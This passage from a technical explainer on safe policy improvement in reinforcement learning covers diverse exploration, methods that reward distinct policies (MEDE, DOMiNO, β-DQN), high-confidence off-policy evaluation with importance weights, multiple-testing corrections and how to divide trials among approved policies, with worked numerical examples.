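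Cohen and colleagues used a mixing value of 0.3 on the grid, where their learning algorithm directly maximised the importance-sampling estimate. They needed 0.9 for Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, and Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing itself up, because the algorithm they used there did not try to maximise that estimate. At 0.9, the policies followed an older one at nine steps in ten. With less mixing, diverse exploration still beat the single-policy version but took many more rounds.

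### Rewarding policies for being recognisable

Nothing in bootstrapping asks the candidates to differ. If the data point clearly to one solution, every resample may lead to it. Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, add an explicit incentive. Their method, MEDE, trains several policies with labels z, together with a network called a discriminator, which guesses from a state and an action which policy was running. Policy z maximises the expected sum of

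rₜ − log π(aₜ | sₜ, z) + log p(z | sₜ, aₜ)

where p(z | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label. With four policies that all behave alike, the discriminator can only guess, p is 1/4 and the last term costs each policy 1.39 points per step. When the policies are easy to recognise, the cost is close to zero. The middle term rewards randomness. Without it, each policy could become recognisable simply by collapsing into a different deterministic rule.

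The bonus is closely related to the KL divergence. The MEDE paper proves that policies that are easier to tell apart in a state have a larger KL divergence there, summed over both directions. A single discriminator therefore replaces comparisons between every pair of policies, which would number 45 for ten policies. But the bonus shares a weakness of action-based measures, since a harmless quirk like that of the idle footballer could earn it.

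In a task with four equally good goals, four MEDE policies each went to a different goal. With two goals and three policies, two policies went to the closer goal. On Hopper and Walker, two simulated robots that earn reward for running forwards, four policies earned about as much as the single policy learned by soft actor-critic, a standard method that also rewards randomness.

Policies that were both good and distinct became harder to find as the number of policies grew. DIAYN, a similar method that the experimenters adapted for comparison, averaged 2,234 on Hopper with ten policies, compared with 3,289 for soft actor-critic. With more than 20 policies, both MEDE and DIAYN began to produce degenerate ones. The experimenters suspect this happened because all the policies shared one network. For a four-legged robot that could run in any direction, they had to give each policy its own network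 because otherwise all the policies ran the same way.

### Keeping the return above a bar

In MEDE, a policy may give up any amount of reward if it gains enough in recognisability. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) makes good performance a condition instead:

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to J(πᵢ) ≥ c J(π*) for every i

With c = 0.9 and a best possible return of 100, every policy must have a return of at least 90. The condition only makes sense if returns are positive. On the plain grid, the best return is −6, and 90% of that is −5.4, which no policy can reach. The designer would first have to rescale the returns.

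The learner enforces the condition with a weight for each policy, known as a Lagrange multiplier. It trains each policy on the diversity reward plus the weight times the task reward, raising the weight while the policy's return is below the required level and lowering it when the return is above. Because nobody knows the best return in advance, the learner has to use an estimate, such as the return of a policy trained only on the task.

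DOMiNO measures diversity by the distance between the policies' state occupancies, meaning how often each policy visits each state. One version of its diversity reward pushes the policies apart. Another, modelled on the Van der Waals force between molecules, also pulls together policies that are too far apart, so the designer can choose how different they should be. On simulated bodies, the method found distinct ways of moving.

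A learner can train all the policies together, as DOMiNO does, or one at a time. Training n policies together means keeping n(n − 1)/2 pairs apart, while a policy trained alone only has to differ from the earlier ones. But when policies are trained one at a time, an early policy can leave no room for a later one. Suppose that each policy is a number between 0 and 1, two policies have to be at least 1 apart, and the best return is at 0.5. Joint training finds 0 and 1, but a learner that trains one policy at a time picks 0.5 first, and no second policy is far enough from it.

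If the required distance is halved to 0.5, the greedy learner can add 0 or 1 to its set. Fu and colleagues prove that with half the required distance, the greedy learner's total return is always at least that of the best joint solution. Each policy it picks rules out at most one member of the joint solution, because two members within half the original distance of the same policy would be too close to each other. The proof applies only to true distances, so it does not cover the KL divergence.

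Masood and Doshi-Velez also train policies one after another, adding to each policy's return a multiple of its MMD from the most similar earlier policy. To adapt the method to stored hospital records, where nobody can try out a new treatment policy, they compare how likely each policy makes the recorded trajectories. They hope a doctor could then choose between treatments that work about equally well, such as several small doses for one patient and a single large dose for another who might forget to take the small ones.

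Policies trained separately can end up exploring the same things. Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Learning General World Models in a Handful of Reward-Free Deployments*, give the example of a map with two informative regions, where independently trained policies all head for the same one. Their method instead chooses each new policy for the information it would add to what the earlier ones will collect. It estimates this largely in a learned model of the environment, from how much the final states of imagined trajectories differ. In theory, choosing policies greedily in this way, one at a time, achieves at least 63% of the maximum possible information gain.

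The model also lets the agent train its explorers before running them. MEDE and DOMiNO instead collect data with policies that are still learning, including those below the required performance. This is harmless in a simulator, but an operator who has to avoid bad episodes can't use either method in this form on the real system.

### Many policies from two learned functions

Training a separate network for each policy takes a lot of computation. *β-DQN* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a set of policies from two functions. The first, Q(s, a), is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The standard algorithm DQN (deep Q-network) already learns this function. The second, β(a | s), estimates how often action a occurs in state s in the stored data.

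Suppose that in some state the data and the estimates are as follows.

| Action | Share of the data, β | Estimated return, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 70% | 5 |
| Right | 27% | 4 |
| Left | 3% | 8 |

The high value for "left" rests on very little data and may be an error. A purely exploiting policy ignores actions with a share of 5% or less and goes up. The other policies come in two families:

- **Coverage policies** pick at random among the actions whose share is at most δ. If there are none, they exploit. With δ = 0.05 the agent goes left.
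- **Correction policies** choose the action with the highest value of αQ + (1 − α)Q̂, where Q̂ replaces the estimate for rare actions with the lowest value in that state, here 4. (This α is unrelated to the mixing weight.) For "left" this gives 4 + 4α, so the agent goes up if α is less than 1/4 and left if it is more.

Zhang and colleagues used two coverage policies and eleven correction policies, with α from 0 to 1. Before each episode, the agent looks back over the last 1,000 episodes. If there is a policy it has not run in that time, it runs that one. Otherwise it adds a bonus to each policy's average return and picks the policy with the highest total. The bonus is the average share of steps on which the policy departed from pure exploitation. The window is limited because the policies change as Q and β change.

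The bonus cannot exceed 1, so its influence depends on the size of the rewards. It determines the choice in a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and has not yet given any reward, but it has little effect in a game with returns of 30 or 40.

Zhang and colleagues tested β-DQN on six navigation tasks with rare rewards and five simplified Atari games, with ten runs of five million steps for each. On the navigation tasks, its average success rate was 83%, compared with 49% for DQN and 82% for random network distillation, a method that seeks out novel states. On the hardest of these tasks, however, β-DQN succeeded only 16% of the time, compared with 39% for random network distillation. On the games, β-DQN averaged 52 points, DQN 36 and random network distillation 23. β-DQN needed 39% more computing time than DQN.

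Variety helped up to a point. Each of three policies did worse alone than a set of policies did, but a set of 23 did about as well as a set of 13. The policies in these sets also differ widely in quality, and a coverage policy on its own learned little in most of the tasks. The agent learns which policies are worth running by trying them, so some episodes go poorly.

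## Testing candidates before they are deployed

Off-policy evaluation estimates a candidate policy's return from episodes already collected with another policy, without running the candidate. High-confidence off-policy evaluation also gives a lower bound that the candidate's true performance exceeds with a stated probability.

### Reweighting old episodes

If a candidate π would produce some trajectory twice as often as the behaviour policy π_b did, that trajectory should count double. The probability of a trajectory under π is

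Pr(τ | π) = p(s₁) π(a₁ | s₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) π(a₂ | s₂) p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) …

The agent doesn't know the starting and transition probabilities p. But they are the same under both policies, so they cancel when it divides one trajectory probability by the other:

w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_b) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Only the two policies' action probabilities remain, and the agent knows both. The product w(τ)R(τ) is the importance-weighted return. Its average over the behaviour policy's trajectories is

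Σ_τ Pr(τ | π_b) × [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_b)] × R(τ) = Σ_τ Pr(τ | π) R(τ) = J(π)

so the estimate is right on average. Suppose that the behaviour policy made two choices with probability 0.5 each, that the candidate would make each of them with probability 0.9, and that the return was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, and the weighted return is about 2.6. A single weighted return can therefore lie far above the highest possible return, although the average cannot.

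The calculation assumes that the world stays the same between collecting the data and running the candidate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, warn that the guarantees are only approximate if it changes, and note that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily because conditions change.

The behaviour policy must also sometimes take every action that the candidate would take. If it never takes one of them, the data don't show what that action leads to, and the estimate in effect gives those episodes a return of zero. This makes the estimate too low, which is safe but can rule out good candidates. Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, generated 40 random problems with such gaps. In 26 of them, no valid test could approve the candidate, however much data was available, and in 18 of those 26 the candidate was better than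 the behaviour policy.

### From an estimate to a lower bound

Thomas and colleagues offer several ways to turn weighted returns into a lower bound. Cohen and colleagues chose the one-sided t-test for diverse exploration because it performs well and is quick to compute. With n weighted returns, the bound is

X̄ − t × s / √n

where X̄ is their mean, s is their standard deviation and t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 32 and 95% confidence, t is about 1.70.

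Suppose two candidates each have an estimated mean of 0.70, and the bar is 0.62. The first has a standard deviation of 0.20, so its bound is 0.70 − 1.70 × 0.035, or about 0.64, and it passes. The second has a standard deviation of 0.60, so its bound is about 0.52 and it fails. The second may be just as good, but the agent has too little evidence for it.

### Why long episodes are a problem

The weight is a product with one factor per step, so small differences compound. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the behaviour policy to make each move in a trajectory, the weight is 2.6 after 10 steps and about 13,800 after 100. Weights average 1, so trajectories with such large weights must be rare, and the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes one.

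Much smaller weights can also make a good candidate fail the test. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two equally good moves with a fair coin at every step, and every episode has a return of exactly 0.70. Every candidate then has a performance of 0.70, and the weighted returns vary only because the weights do. The table gives the 95% bound from 32 trajectories, assuming that the sample mean and standard deviation equal the true values.

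| Candidate's chance of making the first move | Bound with 10-step episodes | Bound with 100-step episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, like the behaviour policy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 55% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.55 | −0.78 |

A candidate that differs from the coin by five percentage points passes the 0.62 threshold in short episodes but fails it badly in long ones. A candidate that differs by ten percentage points fails in both.

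The table also shows that candidates close to the behaviour policy have an advantage, because their weights stay near 1 and their bounds are therefore tighter. Cohen and colleagues point out that this hinders learning over several rounds. An agent that collects its data with one policy tends to approve similar policies, which then collect similar data. Pooling data from several different policies, as diverse exploration does, spreads the advantage more evenly among candidates.

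Bounds that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution are affected even more, because many of them depend on the largest possible value. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tested this in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* on a simplified Mountain Car with episodes of only 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, while the largest in 100,000 trajectories was 316 and the mean was 0.191. The standard Hoeffding bound, which scales with the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million on the candidate's performance. Their own bound, which caps extreme weighted returns before averaging, gave 0.154.

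Other methods avoid the long product of importance weights. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes methods that estimate the return from a learned model of the environment or a learned value function, and "doubly robust" methods that combine a value function with importance sampling. A learned model can give tight bounds for long episodes, but errors in the model can make those bounds wrong.

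### Setting the bar

Diverse exploration keeps its training and test data separate because the learner picks a candidate that does well on the training data, so the candidate's score there is partly luck. Most of the data goes to the test set, since a candidate is useless if it can't be confirmed. *SNPL* (2025) proposes using the same data for both training and testing when the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that no single data point changes its output much.

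The bar also comes from the test set. Cohen and colleagues apply the t-test to the unweighted returns of all the policies deployed so far, as if a single mixture had produced them, and use the lower bound as the bar. If the first 32 test trajectories have a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the bar is 0.62. With 320 trajectories and the same mean and standard deviation, it would be 0.65, because more data make the bound tighter. The bar also rises as the deployed policies improve.

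This bar is lenient for two reasons. It is a cautious estimate of past performance, so in the first round a candidate with a true performance of 0.63 would count as safe even though the deployed policy's is about 0.66. It also averages over the whole history, so it lags behind the newest policies if they are much better than the early ones.

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use a stricter rule for tasks with one decision per episode, such as ranking search results. They deploy a new policy only if its lower bound is at least the current policy's upper bound. With t-test bounds and the figures above, a candidate would need a lower bound of 0.70 instead of 0.62. At any given time, the chance of deploying a worse policy is at most 2δ, because at least one of the two bounds would have to fail.

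A test can also compare the candidate with the baseline directly. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) criticise the 2015 method for treating the baseline's performance as known when it is usually an estimate. They instead bound the difference in performance between the two policies. Their policies treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff, so only people with scores between the old and new cutoffs affect the difference.

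### Testing ten candidates at once

If an agent tests ten candidates whose true performance is exactly at the bar, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

Cohen and colleagues correct for this with a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It uses each candidate's p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the candidate's true performance were exactly at the bar. The two candidates with a mean of 0.70 have p-values of about 0.015 and 0.23. The agent sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no higher than this limit and approves the candidates with the k smallest p-values. Here is an example with invented p-values.

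| Rank k | p-value | Limit, 0.05 × k/10 | Within the limit? | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.080 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.050 | no | no |

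Four candidates pass. The third is over its own limit but passes because a lower-ranked candidate is within its limit. Without a correction, six would have passed. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, each candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.05/10 = 0.005, so only two would have passed.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of approved policies that are unsafe, counting a round without approvals as zero. This differs from the chance that any unsafe policy is approved. Suppose the agent approves four policies in every round, and exactly one of them is unsafe in one round out of five. The expected share is 1/5 × 1/4 = 5%, which meets the limit, but the agent approves an unsafe policy in 20% of rounds. With ten approvals per round, it could do so in 50% of rounds and still meet the limit. The two measures agree only when all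 the candidates are unsafe, because then any approval makes the share 100%.

Diverse exploration divides its episodes equally among the approved policies, so the limit also keeps the expected share of episodes run by newly approved unsafe policies to 5%. That may be enough if the operator cares about total revenue, but not if a single bad policy would be unacceptable.

The limit also depends on how the tests are related. The usual proof covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, but here all ten candidates share the same 32 trajectories. Without any assumption about how the tests are related, the guaranteed limit for ten candidates would be about 15% instead of 5%.

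An operator who wants to limit the chance of any wrong approval can use simultaneous lower bounds, which all hold at once with 95% confidence. Cho and colleagues compute them from the correlations between the candidates' estimates. Near-identical candidates add little risk, so a Bonferroni correction would be too strict for them. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies simultaneous bounds to language models that draw N answers and return the best-scoring one. It chooses the N with the highest lower bound on improvement, or keeps N = 1 if no bound is positive. Its no-harm guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

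### How far to trust the 5%

The t-test assumes that the mean of the weighted returns is roughly normally distributed, which can be false even for fairly large samples. Thomas and colleagues therefore call a method "semi-safe" if it fails to be safe only because it relies on a reasonable but false assumption like this one.

With importance weights, the error is often on the cautious side. Most samples contain too few of the rare large values, so their mean is too low, and a sample with one of these values has a large standard deviation. Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a skewed distribution 100,000 times for each sample size. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the sample size grew to 2,000. The error rate of a bootstrap bound stayed near 5% throughout, and their assumption-free bound was never wrong. But the assumption-free bound needs more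 data. In one experiment on Mountain Car, it led to an improvement with 900 trajectories but never with 50.

The test can also pass candidates that it should reject. For example, a candidate may be so close to the behaviour policy that all its weights are about 1, and have a return of 0.65 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its performance is 0.6175, just below the required 0.62. But 19% of samples of 32 trajectories contain no returns of 0. In those samples the standard deviation is zero and the bound is 0.65, so the candidate passes. This error rate is almost four times the stated one.

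Wang's results suggest that normal approximations are unreliable at very strict confidence levels too. On 189 random problems, the best possible rate of gathering evidence ranged from 0.014 to 19.4 times the rate that the normal approximation implies. The best possible rate was lower than the implied rate on 47% of the problems, so no valid test can gather evidence as fast there as a test based on the approximation is supposed to.

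Reusing test data causes a different problem. Thomas and colleagues describe two versions of their algorithm, Daedalus. The original discards its test data each time it approves a policy, while Daedalus2 keeps them, as diverse exploration does. Suppose a policy passes its test in round 1 and then collects the training data for round 2. The agent learns a new candidate from these training data and tests it partly on the test data from round 1. Because those test data helped determine the new candidate, they are not independent of it, which biases the test. Thomas and colleagues expected this bias to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set.

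The risk of approving an unsafe policy also grows with each round, even with fresh data. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of at least one unsafe approval in k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, at which point it no longer guarantees anything.

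The error rates in experiments were much lower. Thomas and colleagues found no wrong approvals on a grid and in a simulation of online advertising, and fewer than 0.6% on Mountain Car. Cohen and colleagues reported rates well below 5% on all three of their tasks. This is probably because few candidates in these tasks fell just short of the bar, where mistakes are most common.

### Tests that allow constant checking

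An ordinary 95% bound is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If the agent checks after every episode and stops at the first success, it has many chances to succeed by luck. A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) defines it as a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value.

Wang builds a test of this kind from an imaginary betting game. The agent starts with a wealth of 1, and after each logged episode multiplies it by

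1 + λ(w − 1)R

where R lies between 0 and 1 and λ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen before the episode. The average of (w − 1)R is exactly the candidate's advantage over the behaviour policy, so no separate bar is needed. With λ = 0.5, an episode with a weight of 1.5 and a return of 0.8 raises the wealth by 20%. The agent approves the candidate once its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. If the candidate is no better than the behaviour policy, the wealth does not grow on average, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality says that the chance of its ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ.

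Wang's full method adds side bets on which actions the behaviour policy will take. The agent knows the action probabilities, so the odds are fair and the side bets earn nothing on average, but they can offset losses on the main bet, which allows a higher stake. Wang also proves that every valid test needs at least log(1/δ)/K* episodes on average, where K* is the smallest KL divergence between the true distribution of logged episodes and one with the same action probabilities in which the candidate is no better.

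The table compares methods at δ = 0.001. In the memory tasks, the candidate has to remember a cue for some number of steps before making a choice. The last three columns give the median number of episodes before approval.

| Task | Minimum average for any valid test | Wang's test | Betting without side bets | Capped 2015 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, no delay | 25 | 31 | 52 | 1,024 |
| Memory, one step | 60 | 76 | 182 | 2,048 |
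| Memory, two steps | 151 | 200 | 442 | 4,096 |
| Random problem | 2,349 | 3,647 | 8,474 | 65,536 |

Part of the gap between Wang's test and the 2015 bound arises because Wang checked the bound only when the sample size had doubled. In environments chosen to make false approvals as likely as possible, Wang's test wrongly approved 2.5% of candidates at δ = 0.05. The 2015 bound approved none, which again shows how strict it is.

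The table also shows that better tests do not remove the difficulty of long episodes. Each extra step of delay more than doubles the minimum, and Wang proves that no choice of off-policy estimator changes it. A test can go below the minimum only by assuming something about the environment, and its guarantee fails where the assumption is false. The exact version has to list every possible episode, which is practical only up to a few thousand episodes. Wang gives a looser version for larger problems.

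These guarantees apply to a candidate fixed before the test begins. An agent can test ten such candidates by giving each a tenth of δ, which raises the minimum number of episodes by only 77% at δ = 0.05, because that number depends on the logarithm of δ. But dividing δ does not help with a candidate that the agent learned using earlier test results. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) avoids that problem in one-decision tasks by evaluating each newly learned policy on the next sample, which cannot have influenced that policy.

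Another approach is to change the candidate so that it is easier to approve. Diverse exploration does this by mixing in an old policy at random steps. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the old policy when the data leave the right choice unclear. Its learner finds the policy that looks best and others that look nearly as good, and defers to the old policy when they disagree. It makes five versions that defer to different degrees, tests each at a fifth of δ and deploys the first that passes.

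In simulations with one choice between two treatments, the method kept wrong approvals at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more data points it found improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 method did. With 500 or fewer, simply testing the best-looking policy worked better.

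## Dividing the trials among the approved policies

Once several policies have passed their tests, the agent has to decide how often to run each. With m approved policies and n trajectories to collect, diverse exploration runs each policy n/m times, whereas ordinary safe policy improvement runs a single policy n times.

All the approved policies should perform acceptably, so the choice among them matters mainly for the data they produce. The agent will use the new trajectories to learn and test its next candidates, and it doesn't yet know what those candidates will be.

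### The variance of a pooled estimate

An agent can estimate a candidate's return from several policies' data at once. It weights each trajectory according to the policy that produced it, then averages all the weighted returns. The pooled estimate is right on average as long as every policy sometimes takes each action the candidate would take. For candidate j, the variance of this estimate is

Varⱼ = (k₁vⱼ₁ + k₂vⱼ₂ + … + kₘvⱼₘ) / n²

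where kₜ is the number of trajectories from policy t, and vⱼₜ is the variance of a single weighted return when policy t collects the data. This variance is usually low if the candidate resembles policy t and high if it does not.

Suppose the agent has approved policies A and B, and the next round will include one candidate that resembles A and one that resembles B. A weighted return has a variance of 1 if the candidate resembles the policy that collected the data and 9 if it resembles the other one. The table shows the variance of each estimate for 40 trajectories, assuming for simplicity that the agent uses all of them for testing.

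| Division of the trials | A-like candidate | B-like candidate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from A | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 40 from B | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 20 from each | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If the agent runs only A, the A-like candidate has a much better chance of passing its test, even if the two candidates are equally good. The equal split removes this bias without changing the average variance.

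Cohen and colleagues therefore aim to make the variances as equal as possible. For r candidates, they look for the division that minimises

Spread = (1/r) Σⱼ | Varⱼ − V̄ |

where V̄ is the average of the r variances. In the example, the spread is 0.1 if the agent runs one policy and 0 if it splits the trials equally. An agent that knew the next candidates and their variances could calculate the best division, but here it has to choose without that knowledge.

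### What the theorems prove

Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems comparing the equal split with an agent that picks one of the same m policies at random and runs it n times.

Theorem 2 says that both agents have the same average variance. With n/m trajectories from each policy, the variance for candidate j is

Varⱼ = (1/n²) Σₜ (n/m) vⱼₜ = (1/m) Σₜ (vⱼₜ / n)

and vⱼₜ/n is the variance that would result from running policy t alone. The equal split therefore gives each candidate the average of its m single-policy variances. Averaging over the candidates as well gives the theorem.

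Theorem 1 concerns how far a division is from the unknown best one. Cohen and colleagues measure this distance by adding up the absolute differences between each policy's shares in the two divisions. With 40 trajectories and four policies, for example, the distance between (10, 10, 10, 10) and (40, 0, 0, 0) is 30 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 60.

The proof starts with the greatest possible distance from a given division whose smallest share is k_min. In any other division, the policies that gain trajectories already had at least k_min between them, so together they gain at most n − k_min. The remaining policies lose the same number, so the distance is at most 2n − 2k_min. Giving all n trajectories to the policy with the smallest share reaches this limit.

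When n trajectories are divided among m policies, the smallest share can't exceed n/m, and only the equal split reaches that value. The equal split therefore has the smallest worst-case distance, 2n − 2n/m. With four policies and 40 trajectories, that distance is 60, compared with 80 for running a single policy.

The theorem also compares the equal split with running a single policy chosen at random. If the best division gives k*ₜ trials to policy t, then giving all n trials to policy t is a distance of 2(n − k*ₜ) from it. The k*ₜ add up to n, so these distances average 2n − 2n/m, whatever the best division is. The equal split is never farther away than that, and it is often closer. If the best division were (20, 10, 5, 5), the equal split would be 20 away and a random single policy would be 60 away on average.

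However, Theorem 1 bounds the distance to the best division and does not directly bound the spread. Cohen and colleagues note that the spread is a convex function of the division, and infer that a closer division gives more equal variances. This inference holds along a straight line to the best division, but it can fail for divisions that lie in different directions from it.

Suppose there are three behaviour policies and two candidates. Candidate X has per-trajectory variances of 2, 3 and 11 under policies 1, 2 and 3, and candidate Y has a variance of 2 under all three. The best division gives all 40 trajectories to policy 1, which makes the two candidates' variances equal. Moving 20 trajectories to policy 2 gives a division at a distance of 40 from the best one, and the variances differ by 0.0125. Moving only 10 to policy 3 gives a distance of 20, but the variances differ by 0.056.

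### A direct argument for the equal split

Convexity leads to a result about the spread itself, without any distances. Each candidate's variance is a weighted sum of the shares kₜ. The spread is an average of absolute values of such sums, so it is convex: if several divisions are averaged, the spread of the result is at most the average of their spreads. The equal split is the average of the m single-policy divisions, and therefore

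Spread(equal split) ≤ (1/m) Σₜ Spread(all n to policy t).

So the equal split does at least as well as a randomly chosen single policy on average. It does no better if all the behaviour policies favour the same candidates. In the example with candidates X and Y, the difference between the two variances is 0, 0.025 or 0.225 for the three single policies. The average is 0.083, which is also the difference for the equal split. A particular single policy can do better than the equal split, as policy 1 does here, but the agent would have to know which one to pick.

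A similar argument shows that the equal split is the most cautious choice if the agent cannot tell in advance which policy will be most useful. If we reassign the shares of any unequal division among the policies in every possible way, each policy gets n/m trajectories on average. By convexity, the average spread of these reassigned divisions is at least that of the equal split, so at least one of them has a spread no smaller than the equal split's.

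Equal variances are a questionable goal, since an agent can achieve them by making all its estimates equally bad. For example, variances of 0.20 and 0.20 have a lower spread than 0.02 and 0.03. Minimising the largest variance is a more sensible goal. The largest variance is also a convex function of the division, so both arguments still apply. In the example with policies A and B, the equal split reduces the largest variance from 0.225 to 0.125.

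### Fairer tests can mean fewer approvals

The t-test depends on the standard error, which is the square root of the variance. When two variances move closer together while their average stays the same, the average of their square roots rises. With 40 trajectories from A, the standard errors are about 0.16 and 0.47, which average 0.32. With the equal split, both are 0.35.

The table shows how this affects the tests if both candidates' true performance is 0.4 above the bar, the estimates are normally distributed, and the agent knows their variances.

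| Division of the trials | Trajectories | A-like candidate passes | B-like candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 40 | 81% | 21% |
| Half from each | 40 | 30% | 30% |
| All from A | 400 | 100% | 85% |
| Half from each | 400 | 97% | 97% |

With 40 trajectories, sharing the trials slightly raises the B-like candidate's chance of approval but greatly lowers the A-like one's, so the expected number of approvals falls from about 1.0 to 0.6. With 400 trajectories, sharing raises the expected number from 1.85 to 1.95. Diverse exploration keeps its test data from round to round, so any such loss of approvals should be greatest in the early rounds.

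### Better ways to combine the data

The average variance stays the same only because the pooled estimate gives every weighted return equal influence. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this can increase the variance in tasks with one decision per episode. In its example, the agent has one data point from a policy similar to the candidate and one from a very different policy. The pooled estimate has a variance of 64.27, which drops to 4.27 if the agent discards the data point from the different policy.

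They propose two alternatives. One gives each policy's data an influence inversely proportional to its variance, which Agarwal and colleagues prove is the best fixed weighting by policy. In their example, this reduces the variance to 4.19, slightly less than discarding the data point altogether. For policies A and B with 20 trajectories each, it gives both candidates a variance of

1 / (20/1 + 20/9) = 0.045

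instead of 0.125. Under the same assumptions as before, each candidate would then pass its test about 60% of the time, so the expected number of approvals would be 1.2, more than with either method in the table.

The agent doesn't know the true variances, so it estimates them from the data. This is risky for long episodes, because if a sample happens to contain none of the rare large weights, the estimated variance is too low and the agent gives that policy's data too much influence.

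The other alternative, the balanced estimator, does not need these variances. It divides the candidate's probability of producing a trajectory by the average probability across all the behaviour policies, weighted by their shares of the trials. Suppose policies A and B each run half the trials. A goes right with probability 0.9 at every step, B with probability 0.1, and the candidate behaves just like A. If B goes right three times in a row, the ordinary weight is 0.729/0.001 = 729. The balanced weight is 0.729 divided by the average of 0.729 and 0.001, or about 2.

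Agarwal and colleagues prove that the balanced estimator never has a higher variance than the simple pooled one. It also works if some behaviour policies never take an action that the candidate would take, as long as at least one does. In their example the balanced estimator has a variance of 12.43, which is worse than with inverse-variance weights, but in their experiments it did better when the behaviour policies were more alike. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) removes the need to choose between them by giving an estimator that has the lowest possible variance in every case, given good enough estimates of the expected rewards.

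Cohen and colleagues suggest adding other importance-sampling estimators to diverse exploration as future work. Using the balanced estimator would require changing the safety test, because the test assumes that all the weighted returns have the same expected value. Balanced returns from different policies generally have different expected values, although their overall average is still correct.

*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) bounds the variance of each candidate's estimate, which neither of the 2018 theorems does. It combines the balanced estimator with control variates, which are quantities with known averages that help to cancel out noise. With the best possible coefficients for these quantities, splitting n trials equally among m policies gives at most m times the variance of running the best single policy for all n trials. With four policies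 and 40 trajectories, each candidate's estimate is therefore at least as good as one from 10 trajectories of whichever policy suits that candidate best. The best policy can differ between candidates, and the agent does not need to know which it is. But the agent must estimate the coefficients, and 40 trajectories may be too few to do this well.

### When the candidates are known

A factor of m is a large loss if there are many policies and only a few produce useful data. In one example with 51 sampling distributions, He and Owen used 10,000 preliminary draws to choose the shares. This reduced the variance about 19-fold compared with equal shares, without any control variates.

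In *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, Biswas and Zhu (2026) study how to divide trials for known candidates in one-decision tasks, where data from some policies cost more than data from others. They aim to minimise the largest variance among the candidates' estimates. In a simulation based on a trial of HIV drugs, taking equal numbers of observations from five policies made this variance 2.5 times as high as under the best division of the same budget. The best division took 81% of the observations from the cheapest policy and none from two others. Prices explain part of this difference, so the penalty for an equal split could be smaller where all trials cost the same. In three other simulations, a rule that adjusts the division as data arrive had 15% to 21% less error on the worst-estimated candidate than spending the same amount on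 each policy.

*Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead designs a single new behaviour policy for evaluating several known candidates. If the candidates are similar enough, this estimates each one with less noise than running them separately with the same total number of samples. If there are safety tests, however, the agent would first have to approve the new behaviour policy.

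None of these methods works for diverse exploration without changes, because the agent learns its candidate policies only after it has collected the data. It could learn them first and then choose trials that suit them, but it would have to learn them without the newest training data.

### The 2018 experiments

Cohen and colleagues compared diverse exploration with safe policy improvement on the grid with diagonal steps, Mountain Car and Acrobot. Safe policy improvement, the baseline, runs the same loop with one candidate per round. It closely resembles the Daedalus2 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, except that the baseline's bar rises from round to round.

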